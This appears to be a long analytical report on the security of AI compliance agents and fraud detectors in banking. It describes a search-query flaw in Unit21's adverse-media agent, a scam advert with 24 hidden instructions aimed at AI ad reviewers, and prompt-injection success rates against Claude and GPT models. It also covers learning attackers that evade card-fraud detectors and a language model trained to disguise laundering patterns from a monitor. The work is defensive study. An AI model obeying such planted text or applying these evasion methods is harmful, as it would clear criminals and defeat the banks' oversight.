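The second test concerned news searches, in which the customer's name is part of a search engine query. In early 2026 Unit21, a company that sells compliance agents to banks and payment firms, hired the security firm Doyensec to attack its platform. The only public account appears to be Unit21's own, written by Gal Perelman, who leads product marketing there.

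*Risk Decisions in the Era of AI* (Perelman, 2026) describes a test of one of the agent's tasks, searching for bad press about a customer. Ordinary software copied the name from the customer's record into a search query without checking it for special characters. Search engines treat some punctuation marks as search instructions, and one of these excludes every page that contains a given word. Doyensec created a record for a well-known person and added that mark to the surname. The search left out the pages about that person and returned material about somebody unrelated, and the agent's summary reported no bad press.

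The model reasoned soundly from the pages it received, which were about another person and contained no accusation against the customer. The mistake happened before the model read anything, so a better model given the same pages would have had little reason to reach a different conclusion. It might have recalled the bad press from training because this customer was famous, but it could not have done so for an ordinary customer.

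A clean search result is normally some evidence that a customer has no bad press. Suppose 1% of a bank's customers have bad press and a working search finds it nine times out of ten. A clean result then lowers the chance that a customer has bad press from 1% to about 0.1%. If customers can make the search fail, the bank learns nothing from a clean result, and customers with bad press have the most reason to try.

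Unit21 fixed the flaw by removing characters that act as operators before the name reaches the search engine. Many real names contain hyphens and apostrophes, so it makes sense to remove these characters only from the query and keep the original name in the record. Perelman does not say whether Unit21's clients repeated their searches from before the fix. If they did not, any search that failed in this way would still be on file as a clean result.

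According to Perelman, Doyensec also tested extensively for prompt injection and found no complete path from planted text to a harmful result, though it noted that the design left injection theoretically possible. Perelman gives two reasons why Doyensec found no such path. Ordinary code collects the data and clearly marks it as data before the model sees it. The model also can't write database queries or choose which tools to call, which limits what a planted instruction can do.

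The second reason is stronger, but restricting the tools only stops a manipulated model from fetching or changing data. The model still writes the summary, and a favourable summary may be all a criminal wants. Perelman does not report how many attempts Doyensec made or how long it spent on them, so it is hard to say how reassuring the negative result is.

### Where a news search can go wrong

Unit21 has not published its agent's design in detail, but researchers at the University of Luxembourg have published theirs. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for information about a person and gives them a risk score between 0 and 1. Nobody appears to have tested it against manipulation, so the last column of the table is inferred from how the agent works.

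| Step | What the agent does | How bad evidence could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Searches for the name, sometimes with a date of birth or employer | A character or spelling changes what the engine looks for |
| Results | Takes the top ten pages | The damaging article ranks lower |
| Reading | Downloads the pages and drops any it can't parse | The one relevant page fails to load |
| Retrieval | Cuts pages into pieces and selects those closest to each question | The relevant passage is in a piece it does not select |
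| Questions | Rates how likely it is that the page is about a person of this name, how negative it is and how risky the activity is | A page about a namesake gets a high identity rating |
| Verdict | Combines the ratings into a score with a written reason | Irrelevant pages produce the same low score as a clean record |

An error in the first row affects everything below it. If the query excludes the relevant pages, the agent can retrieve, read and rate the remaining pages perfectly and still give a dangerous customer a score near zero.

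Chernakov and colleagues tested the agent with three language models on four groups of people. Prominent computer scientists, chosen because they were unlikely to have committed financial crimes, had average scores between 0.015 and 0.029. People under American sanctions averaged between 0.73 and 0.86. The groups' averages clearly differ, but even with an average of 0.86, about one sanctioned person in seven could have scored zero if all the others scored 1. People on regulators' watchlists, which include people who have been fined or banned, averaged only 0.17 to 0.18.

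The computer scientists are also unusually easy to search for, because the web has many pages about them. A search for an ordinary shopkeeper may find only namesakes. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the agent behaves when none of the pages are about the customer, which is the situation Doyensec created.

### Fixed queries or free searching

Unit21 concluded from the test that ordinary code should do as much of the work as possible, because each task the model does not control is one less opening for manipulation. According to Perelman, code assembled the evidence and the model only reasoned about it, without deciding how to structure a search.

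The punctuation flaw complicates this argument because ordinary code turned a name into a search instruction. Fixed queries can be unsafe too, but they behave the same way every time, so a tester can reproduce a flaw and one correction removes it for every customer. If a model wrote each query afresh, the same punctuation mark might distort one search and not the next, which would make the flaw harder to find and fix.

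But a fixed query finds only what its programmer anticipated. Suppose the bank's software searches for "Paul Renner" together with words such as "fraud" and finds nothing. An agent free to choose its searches might notice on Renner's website that his company used to have another name, search for that name and find a report of a court case. An agent with fixed queries would read the same website but could not search for the old name.

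No published test appears to compare fixed and free searches on the same customers. The closest evidence is *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026), a benchmark by the software company Taktile in which agents looked for bad press about 47 real businesses. When one model planned its investigation before searching, its F1 score for identifying types of wrongdoing rose from 78% to 88%. Different wordings of the same task changed the score by as much as ten points. The way an agent searches matters, although with 47 businesses a ten-point difference may come from a handful of cases. Agents limited to 15 steps did better than those allowed 50, so more freedom did not always help.

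Unit21 has since given its agents more freedom. About ten weeks after the account of the Doyensec test, *Agentic task builder* (Perelman, 2026) announced a search tool in which the agent writes its own queries. In August, *AI task spotlight* (Perelman, 2026) described an example in which the agent proposed seven queries and ran three, the maximum its user had set. Neither announcement mentions a new security test. The limit keeps the work predictable, but the four queries the agent did not run could include the one that would have found the problem.

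A bank could combine the two methods. Ordinary code would run the same basic searches for every customer, using cleaned identity fields, and the agent could add searches but not change or skip the basic ones. A manipulated agent might still misread the basic results, but it could not prevent those searches from running, and the results would stay in the file for a reviewer. This costs more and will turn up more irrelevant pages, but it also gives the bank two sets of results to compare.

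### Signs that the evidence is bad

In the August example, the agent searched for the customer and found a hockey player and some genealogical records, which it correctly judged to be about other people. It reported no bad press, and Perelman calls this kind of "clean, documented negative" a good basis for closing an alert. That may be reasonable for an obscure customer, but the Doyensec test produced nearly the same output for a well-known person whose bad press the search had suppressed, so the bank can't tell the two cases apart from the summary alone.

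It would help to distinguish searches that find pages about the customer with nothing bad in them from searches that find no pages about the customer. Both now count as "nothing found", but only the first kind is evidence of a clean record. To tell them apart, the agent has to check each page against at least one detail besides the name, such as a date of birth, an employer or a town. Unit21's newer tool can do this, and it lists plausible but unconfirmed matches separately. Oracle's *AI Investigator*, a competing product, scores how reputable each source is and how well it matches the customer. These scores help in judging the pages a search returns, but they don't cover pages the search missed.

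An empty search result is more suspicious the more the bank should expect to find. A retired cleaner may not appear on the web at all, but a former minister or the director of a company with 500 employees almost certainly does. The bank can estimate how much to expect from sources the customer doesn't control, such as the company register or a list of public officials. If the search finds nothing about someone who should be well documented, an analyst should repeat it by hand before the bank treats the result as clean.

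The bank can also test the search by regularly screening a few invented customer records that carry the names of people whose convictions made headlines. A clean result for any of them would mean that something in the system had broken. This test catches general failures, such as a change at the search engine, but not a problem confined to one customer's record, such as a punctuation mark in Renner's name.

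For such problems, the bank can use software to check the identity fields for punctuation, invisible characters or mixed alphabets, almost instantly and without a language model. Most flags will be harmless, because people mistype their names or copy them from documents with unusual formatting. Comparing the application form with the passport clears many of these flags, such as an apostrophe that appears on both. If a character appears only on the form, the bank can correct it, repeat the search and see whether the results change.

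That comparison is one example of a more general signal, disagreement between two independent searches. The second search could take the name from the passport instead of the form, or use another search engine or a news archive. Running the same query twice would not help, because both searches would contain the same error.

Comparing the pages that the two searches return is better than comparing the agent's conclusions about them. Ahn and colleagues ran one agent several times on identical cases, and its verdicts agreed only 83% of the time. At that rate, a bank that screened 10,000 businesses a month would get about 1,700 disagreements without any manipulation. The lists of pages should vary much less. If the name on the form and the name in the passport lead to two completely different sets of ten pages, the bank has a specific reason to check the name field.

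The Halifax case shows how early a second search can help. On 7 February 2023, one day after the account opened, the bank's separate check for public officials matched the customer, because its commercial list included the spelling in the passport. Most public officials are not under sanctions, so matching this list but not the sanctions list was not a contradiction. But the match connected the passport spelling to a known person, and the bank could have searched the sanctions list again under any other spellings in that person's entry. Nobody began a review until 20 February. The reviewer then found the sanctions through a news search but wrongly concluded that Britain had lifted them. The account stayed open for four more days and received £75,000 in that time. All 24 payments came after the 7 February match.

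## Hidden instructions written for AI reviewers

Unit21 fixed its search flaw by removing a few characters from a query, but prompt injection can't be fixed this way because the harmful material is ordinary language. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in a document or on a web page, and the model reads it while working for someone else.

Suppose Renner's bank investigates him again. The agent's input contains the bank's policy, the alert, the ledger, Renner's covering letter and the text of his website, all in one sequence. Software can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so that the database never executes the name. A language model has no separate channel for data. It has to interpret Renner's letter to use it, and it does so by the same process it uses for the policy.

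Developers label the source of each part of the input and train models to prioritize the bank's instructions over anything in a document. This makes a model less likely to follow planted text, but it is a learned tendency and can fail.

Renner may not have written all the text in his file. The sender of a payment writes its reference, so an instruction in his ledger could come from a stranger, perhaps one who wants the bank to block Renner's account.

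### A scam advert with 24 hidden messages

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a real attempt to influence an AI reviewer in this way. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. It found a web page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code also contained text for any AI system that checked whether the advert was acceptable. The attackers presented this text as an official update and claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advert.

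The page contained 24 such attempts, which used different methods to hide the message from human visitors or disguise it from security software. The attackers had labelled the methods in the code. Using many methods gave them more chances in one submission, but it also made the page easier to recognise as an attack. About three quarters of the pages Unit 42 found with planted instructions had only one.

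Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of scammers using a malicious injection to try to get past an AI ad reviewer. It knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an AI ad reviewer in real use, and it doesn't name any platform that reviewed this advert.

Earlier attempts were mostly less serious. Job applicants hid text in their CVs asking to be hired, and some academics hid text in their papers asking for favourable reviews. As with the advert, the people under review wrote text for the software that might review them.

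Unit 42 also begins its article by telling AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. This message is well meant, but a model that obeys it has still taken an instruction from a web page.

### From adverts to bank customers

A scammer submitting an advert and a criminal submitting a bank application both supply the material under review, benefit from approval and can try again after a rejection. Neither needs the model to steal data or move money, because approval is enough.

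The planted text in the advert was partly an instruction and partly a false statement, and a bank would find the two hard to separate. Suppose Renner writes in his covering letter that a colleague at the branch has already checked his invoices. An honest customer could write the same sentence. It contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would pass it, but an agent that relied on it might skip the check. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the techniques for getting around models' safeguards as social engineering, which includes posing as an authority. The bank can verify such a claim by looking for the colleague's check in its own records.

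The comparison fails in several ways. An ad reviewer may have little evidence besides the page, whereas a bank also has a ledger and can consult registers that the customer doesn't control. A scammer can see that an advert has gone live, but a bank customer whose alert is cleared usually hears nothing. The scammer can also easily abandon a web address, while each bank application requires an identity, and the bank keeps the documents. Analysts such as OnePay's make the final decision, so a manipulated recommendation would have less effect if they looked beyond the agent's report.

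Unit 42's classification of attacker aims does not include passing a bank's checks, so applying the case to compliance agents is an inference. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include prompt injection among the threats in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, their survey of attacks on financial AI, and note that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks. Their classification shows how such an attack could work in finance, but it is not evidence that criminals have used one against a bank.

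### Results against fixed attacks

A fixed test replays a set of known attacks against each new model. The security firm Gray Swan built one from public competitions in which people tried to manipulate AI agents. The test's 37 scenarios cover coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data or making an unauthorised payment.

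Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports results on 1,804 of these attacks. The chance of at least one success was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Opus 5, an earlier Claude model, the chance with 15 attempts was 4.8%. Most of Fable 5.1's failures occurred when it operated a computer through the screen. The attack success rate was 0.0% when it used software tools, which is closest to how a compliance agent works.

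OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable because OpenAI's model had its safeguards switched on, while Gray Swan tested Claude without its special injection filter. Models also tend to do worse if they were targets in the original competitions, because people tailored their attacks to them. Both models have since had successors.

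Results on fixed tests can also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for that model after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test. By September the rate was 4.8%. Gray Swan had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and some requests now went to an older model, so either change could explain the rise.

### Results against attackers who adapt

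Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks and still fail against new ones. So it also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1, with and without a filter that inspects material before the model acts on it.

| Test | Successful attempts, no filter | Scenarios with a success, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios with a success, with filter |
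|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The stronger attacker had trained longer and on more varied attacks. The filter stopped most of this attacker's attempts but protected only two more scenarios, so an attacker who could keep trying would nearly always have got through.

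These rates describe the whole product, which includes an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard sends requests to that model when it detects a possible hacking risk. In the test with the stronger attacker and no filter, the safeguard rerouted about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were among them. The attacker must therefore have succeeded about 89% of the time against Opus 4.8, but it never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

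That is encouraging for the newer model, but Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better. Compliance work should rarely trigger a safeguard against hacking, but a bank could create a similar weakness by sending its simpler cases to a cheaper model.

Anthropic calls the coding test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and risk detection with each attempt. The first reason is weaker for a bank that uses a public model, because an attacker can practise on the same model elsewhere without the bank seeing the attempts. Practice on a different model may also help, since Gray Swan chose attacks for its fixed test partly because they worked on many models. The attacker would still not know the bank's policies, filters or tools.

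OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks by its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also used this approach to train Astra, so the test attacks were similar to those in its training. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once.

Older results show that real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99%. Some scenarios apparently resist repeated attempts, while others give way quickly. A bank can't tell from an average which kind of scenario its own agent resembles.

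The setting and the attacker can matter as much as the model. The software developer Simon Willison describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, and all failed. But VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

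Automated attackers can also find weaknesses that people miss. OpenAI found that the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. That gap is a reason for caution about Doyensec's test of Unit21's platform, which found no complete injection path. Perelman doesn't say in the account of the test whether the testers used an attacker that could learn.

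The main danger for a compliance agent is that planted text makes it rate a customer too favourably. Neither the Gray Swan benchmark nor Anthropic's adaptive tests cover this. A model might refuse to send data to a stranger but still accept a false assurance about an invoice.

A bank can measure how often planted text changes an agent's recommendations by adding the text to copies of files that its analysts escalated, then comparing the agent's recommendations on the originals and the copies. It should run each version several times, because some recommendations would change between runs even without the planted text. If the text turned none of 500 representative files from "escalate" to "dismiss", the bank could be about 95% confident that the true rate for that text was below 0.6%. The result would be weak evidence about how the agent would handle a different text written by someone who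 had learned from failed attempts.

### What each defence guarantees

Better training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A bank therefore also has to limit what happens when the model fails. Some of the five defences in the table still work after the model has failed, and others don't.

| Defence | What it guarantees |
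|---|---|
| Input filter | Nothing firm, but fewer attacks reach the model |
| Marking customer text as data | Nothing firm, but the model is less likely to obey it |
| Limited tool rights | The agent can't take actions that the software forbids |
| Approval by a person | No decision takes effect until someone agrees |
| Second model that never sees the raw text | The customer's wording can't reach the model that decides |

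A filter makes attacks harder, even though a persistent attacker can get past it, as happened in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. If all scenarios had been equally easy, the stronger attacker would have needed about two attempts per success without the filter and eight with it. At a bank, each blocked attempt would also leave a document containing the planted text. An attacker who practises elsewhere leaves fewer such documents, but can't learn from that practice whether the bank's own filter will catch the text.

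PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes spotlighting, Microsoft's version of marking, which sets untrusted text apart from the instructions. The model may still ignore the marks, but marking is worth using because it adds little overhead and doesn't withhold evidence from the agent.

Limited tool rights restrict what an agent can do even if an attacker completely controls the model's output, but they don't stop it from writing a favourable report. The bank can therefore restrict the agent's verdicts too. Its software could accept a recommendation to dismiss an alert only when specified checks against the ledger and the company register have succeeded, while letting the agent escalate any case. Planted text could still influence the agent's judgement, but it could not get an alert dismissed without those checks.

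Microsoft's FIDES system applies a stricter version of this idea, called information flow control. It tracks which information came from untrusted sources and restricts what that information can affect. PYMNTS describes FIDES as a deterministic defence, meaning it does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

A compliance agent can't ignore all untrusted information, because a customer may be giving the true, innocent reason for an odd payment. A bank could let the agent ask questions or escalate a case based on what the customer writes, but require evidence from an independent source before the agent dismisses an alert. This would send a larger number of honest customers to a human analyst, particularly those who have no evidence beyond their own word.

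Even when a human must approve the agent's conclusion, an analyst who reads only the agent's report may approve a manipulated one. The bank can reduce this risk by showing the analyst the original documents and the text extracted from them next to the report. It can also have the analyst make an initial judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, although this loses some of the time the agent saved.

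The bank's software, rather than the model, should decide when approval is necessary. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user before acting. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. However, the test used ambiguous tasks rather than injected instructions, and it relied on the model to follow the policy. A manipulated model might not ask, but software that refuses to close a case without an analyst's approval would still work.

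In the fifth defence, one model reads the customer's documents and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the supplier, the date, the amount and the type of goods. Software checks that each entry has the right format. A second model, which doesn't see the documents, then makes a recommendation using the form, the ledger and the policy.

An attacker could still manipulate the first model into entering a false amount or supplier. The second model would then receive a false fact, much as if Renner had forged the invoice, and the bank could check it against the ledger or with the supplier. The form also leaves out details that might matter, such as an evasive answer or several customers telling the same story word for word. A free-text summary would restore some of these details, but it could also carry the customer's wording to the second model. A better solution is to let a human analyst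 see the originals whenever the form leaves a question open.

The security company Reco found that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty response in 61% of its tests, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. If a bank's software treated an empty response as "nothing found", an attacker could get a clean result even when the model had blocked the attack. The software should send empty responses to a person.

### What planted text reveals

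Unit 42 could identify the scam advert as an attack from the text in its code, without waiting for a victim to complain. A bank can look for the same kind of evidence as soon as a document arrives by making an image of each page, reading the visible words and comparing them with the text the agent would receive. Many scanned documents have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, but this should match the visible words apart from reading errors, so an extra hidden sentence deserves attention.

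This comparison misses visible planted text, which accounted for 37.8% of the delivery methods Unit 42 recorded, more than any other method. To catch it, a bank also needs a filter that detects text meant for an AI reviewer, including in payment references.

Finding hidden instructions doesn't prove that the customer is a criminal. The most common aim in Unit 42's data, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, which Unit 42 classes as low severity and often playful or protective. Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5%. A shop owner's website may contain a message to AI systems because its designer dislikes automated copying. A sentence telling a reviewer to approve this customer is much harder to explain innocently, but the bank still has to establish who wrote it.

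The bank should therefore keep the original text and send the file to an analyst. Software that silently deletes the text and lets the agent continue may make the agent safer, but the analyst loses the evidence. The bank can also search its other files for the same wording, including those of customers it has already approved.

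## A learning attacker against card fraud models

The automated attacker that Anthropic used against Claude learned which planted text worked. An attacker can also learn which payments a bank lets through, and card payments suit this because the payer finds out within seconds whether the payment succeeded. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fraudster that learns from accepted and blocked payments, and tested it on two kinds of fraud detector. Neither detector was a language model, so anything the results suggest about compliance agents is an inference. According to Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026), researchers have largely ignored card fraud detection, so there is little other work to compare the results with.

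### What the attacker knows and controls

A detector judges a payment by its features, which are the facts it receives about the payment. The simulated fraudster faces three kinds:

- features it controls, such as the amount;
- features it knows but can't change, such as the type of card;
- features it can't see, such as the card's earlier payments.

Detectors calculate many features from past payments. Customer features summarise how the cardholder usually pays, and terminal features summarise recent activity at a shop's card terminal. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that fraudsters generally can't find out one terminal feature, the recent number of frauds at that terminal. A criminal could put malware on a cardholder's phone to watch the payments made before the fraud, but doing this for thousands of cards would take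 far more work than stealing the card details. Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025), which used industrial data, also found limits to what fraudsters know about the cards they steal.

The simulated fraudster knows in general how such detectors work, but not how this one weighs its features. Someone attacking an image recognition system can often send it thousands of test images first, but every test the fraudster makes is a real payment, and it loses the card if the payment is blocked. So it has to balance trying something new, which may teach it more, against repeating what already works. Its task is easier than most attackers' in one way, because its payments don't have to look normal to a person. Investigators see only the few that the detector rates as most suspicious.

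### How it learns

In each round the program receives the known features of a different card. It chooses the controllable features at random from a range of values and submits the payment. An accepted payment scores 1 and a blocked one scores 0. The program then shifts the range towards values that scored well. It also learns which features should vary together, since a large amount may be normal at a jeweller's but not at a kiosk. Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. The program started without any payment data, and Lunghi and colleagues used the same settings against every detector.

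The two detectors were a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on each payment, and a neural network. Each ran alongside a fixed rule that blocked any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of values. Both detectors had 95% precision on ordinary synthetic card payments, with recall of 82% for the forest and 81% for the network, but they performed very differently against the learning attacker.

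| Features the attacker can't control | Detector | Success over first 300 attempts | Over first 1,000 | Over all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| None | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Customer and terminal features (hidden) | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Customer and terminal features (hidden) | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |

These percentages are averages over all attempts, including the earliest, so they understate how well the attacker did by the end. When it could control all features, the attacker succeeded against the forest in 75% of 4,000 attempts, or 3,000 times. Only 370 of those successes came in the first 1,000 attempts, so its success rate over the last 3,000 was about 88%, almost as high as against the network.

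### How much warning the bank gets

Each blocked payment leaves a record at the bank. When the attacker controlled all the features, the forest blocked about 255 of the first 300 payments, or 5.7 for every fraud it missed, while the network blocked about 84, or 0.4 for every fraud it missed. The network therefore let through more fraud and gave the bank less warning of it. Accepted frauds also leave evidence, but the bank may have to wait weeks for cardholders to complain.

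The blocks are easier to notice when the attacker works quickly. Suppose a card issuer normally blocks 2,000 payments a day. If that number varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 45, so 255 extra blocks in one day with the forest would be obvious, but 84 with the network might not be. If the attacker spread the attempts over a month, the extra blocks would fall to eight or nine a day with the forest and about three with the network. The issuer would then need a way to link the attempts to one another.

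Blocks also become rarer as the attack improves. The forest blocked 85% of the first 300 attempts but only about 12% of the last 3,000. By then the attacker had learned how to get through, but a manager who saw blocks rise and then fall might conclude that the attacker had given up.

Blocked cards also cost the attacker money. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018), an earlier simulation of a learning fraudster, puts the cost of a stolen card at $50. At that price, the forest's 255 blocks would cost the attacker $12,750, or $283 per accepted payment, while the network's 84 blocks would cost $19 per accepted payment. Over all 4,000 attempts, the cost against the forest falls to about $17 per accepted payment, so an attacker with enough money could recover the early losses, but a poorer one might have to stop.

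An attacker with payment data could avoid most of this expense. Lunghi and colleagues tested a program that imitated a sample of 1,000 genuine payments and learned nothing from the detector's replies. When it controlled all the features, the best version succeeded 85% of the time against the forest. At that rate, the detector would block about 45 of the first 300 attempts instead of 255. A leak of customers' payment records could therefore make an attack cheaper and harder to notice.

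### Features the attacker can't change

With both customer and terminal features out of the attacker's reach, the forest let through 28% of the attacker's payments, compared with 18% of ordinary fraud. The attacker's success rate barely rose over 4,000 attempts, so the attacker learned very little. Terminal features protected the forest more than customer features did. The forest let through 53% of the attacker's payments when only terminal features were out of reach and 74% when only customer features were.

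The network received the same features but let through 97%. A detector evidently has to rely on the facts the attacker can't change enough that the other features can't outweigh them. The imitating program succeeded only 33% of the time against the network in this setting, so a bank that tested its network only with imitated payments could have concluded that the customer and terminal features protected it fairly well.

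Hiding the customer and terminal features from the attacker made no difference in this test. The forest let through the same 28% when the attacker could see them but not change them. Lunghi and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic data, in which customers' and terminals' features come from independent processes. If the finding held more widely, it would be good news for banks, because a fraudster who learned these features still couldn't change two years of someone else's payments.

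The protection was weaker on real payments. Lunghi and colleagues repeated the test on a public set of European card payments from 2013. Nearly all its features are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell which ones a fraudster would control and chose them at random. With three quarters of the features out of the attacker's control, the forest again did better, letting through 64 to 69% of attacks over 4,000 attempts, against 96% for the network. The random choice may have left the attacker in control of the features that mattered most.

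A bank can also vary which features its fraud model uses. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that selects its features at random, with probabilities that take into account how much each one costs to fake. A fraudster may then pay to fake a feature that the detector ignores. Some features, such as an account's age, are expensive to fake because someone has to maintain the account for a long time. A wave of attacks in January 2023 doubled a large online payment company's rate of losses that month. On the company's real payments, the new detector raised F1 by an average of 67.5% compared with older ways of making detectors robust. However, the criminals behind the fraudulent payments had adapted to the company's earlier defences and had no chance to adapt to this detector.

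### How realistic the experiment was

Lunghi and colleagues balanced all their datasets so that half of the payments were fraudulent, compared with only 0.17% in the original European data. With 95% precision and 82% recall on balanced data, the forest must have wrongly blocked about 4.3% of honest payments. Among a million real payments with 0.17% fraud, it would catch about 1,400 frauds but also block some 43,000 honest payments. A card issuer would probably have to make the forest more lenient. It would then let more fraud through from the start and block fewer of the attacker's payments.

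Other simplifications helped the attacker. The detector gave an immediate and final answer, whereas a real bank may accept a payment and block the card later, after an investigator has reviewed the payment. The simulation also had no limit on how often someone could pay, and it used only numerical features, not categorical ones. Lunghi and colleagues say that for such reasons their program is not an immediate threat to any real system.

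The detector also stayed the same throughout the attack and evaluated each payment separately, so even 300 earlier attempts had no effect on how it evaluated the next one. At a real bank, a burst of fraud at one terminal would eventually change that terminal's features, and an analyst might link the attempts long before that.

In a 2018 simulation, Mead and colleagues let a fraudster use 200 stolen cards in turn, choosing a small or a large purchase each time. The fraudster soon learned the best strategy against a fixed detector. When the detector's threshold changed at random after every 64 cards, the fraudster stole a smaller share of the available money, and it did worse still when the threshold changed every 32 or 16 cards. Changing it even more often brought little further benefit. The detector used only three features, so the 16-card interval is not a guide for a real bank, but the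 experiment supports changing a detector before an attacker has finished learning it. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that adapts as fraudsters change their behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a system against an attacker like FRAUD-RLA.

Some of these simplifications favour the bank and others favour the attacker, so the 75% is a poor estimate of what a real fraudster would achieve. The difference between the two detectors is more informative because both faced the same attacker under the same conditions.

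### Attacks that could be real payments

An attack that fools a detector may still be useless if no real payment could produce it. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cut a simple model's recall from 92% to 56% by shifting every feature of a payment by 2.2 units. They used the same European data as Lunghi and colleagues. In that data, 28 of the 30 features are mathematical mixtures of facts that the publishers kept secret, so nobody can tell from it whether a fraudster could cause such shifts.

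In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how limits on altering records affect an attack on a neural network. They used datasets with interpretable features, so they could check each altered record against rules. On a loan application, for example, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, the interest rate and the term. In the first version, they ran the attack freely and discarded impossible records afterwards. In the second, they corrected the record after each step to keep it possible. In the third, they also limited the attack to fields that an attacker can influence. A borrower can change the loan amount requested, for example, but not a credit bureau's records.

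The table gives the average number of possible records on which the attack changed the network's decision.

| Data | Impossible records discarded afterwards | Records corrected during the attack | Corrected, and only fields the attacker can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17 | 13 |

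In the loan data, discarding impossible records after the attack would have made the network look almost safe. An attacker who followed the rules from the start fooled it about 770 times as often, succeeding on roughly a tenth of the test loans. Limiting the attack to the borrower's own fields did not protect the network, because those fields were enough to change its decisions. In the online payment data, the same limit prevented nearly all successful attacks, because the network relied mostly on data the attacker couldn't change. This agrees with FRAUD-RLA's results for the forest.

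The counts include every changed decision, so some may be cases where the network began to flag honest customers by mistake. The attack also used full knowledge of the network's inner workings, which a fraudster would rarely have. FRAUD-RLA's attacker saw only acceptances and blocks, but Lunghi and colleagues checked its payments only for extreme values, not for impossible combinations. No published test seems to combine limited knowledge with realistic payments. We therefore don't know how much of the 75% would remain in such a test, and FraudBench suggests that it could be anywhere from almost none to most, depending on which features the detector uses.

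FraudBench also gives a reason not to assume that tree-based detectors are safer. Zeng and colleagues ran another attack that didn't need to see inside the model, this time without discarding impossible records. They scored each detector on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Under attack, a tree-based model scored higher than the network on the loans (0.18 against 0.12) but lower on the online payments (0.04 against 0.11). Because the ranking changed with the data, a bank has to test its detector on its own data.

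Training the network on examples of attacks raised its score on the loan data from 0.11 to 0.32 under the most realistic version of the first attack. That is about what the ordinary network scored without any attack. Cutting off extreme values in the network's input made no difference on the loan data and lowered the score on the payment data.

### Laundering patterns edited to escape a monitor

A launderer has to disguise a pattern of many payments, and a monitor may judge them together. In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to edit known laundering patterns so that a detector would miss them. The model could add, merge or split accounts and adjust amounts and times. After each edit, the researchers rewarded the model according to how much worse the detector performed.

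Tests of the method used AMLWorld, a public set of synthetic bank payments. One detector was a graph network that used the links between accounts, and the other was a tree-based model that processed payments one by one.

| Version of the data | F1, graph network | F1, tree-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Original patterns | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Edited without feedback | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Edited by the model trained on feedback | 0.50 | 0.38 |

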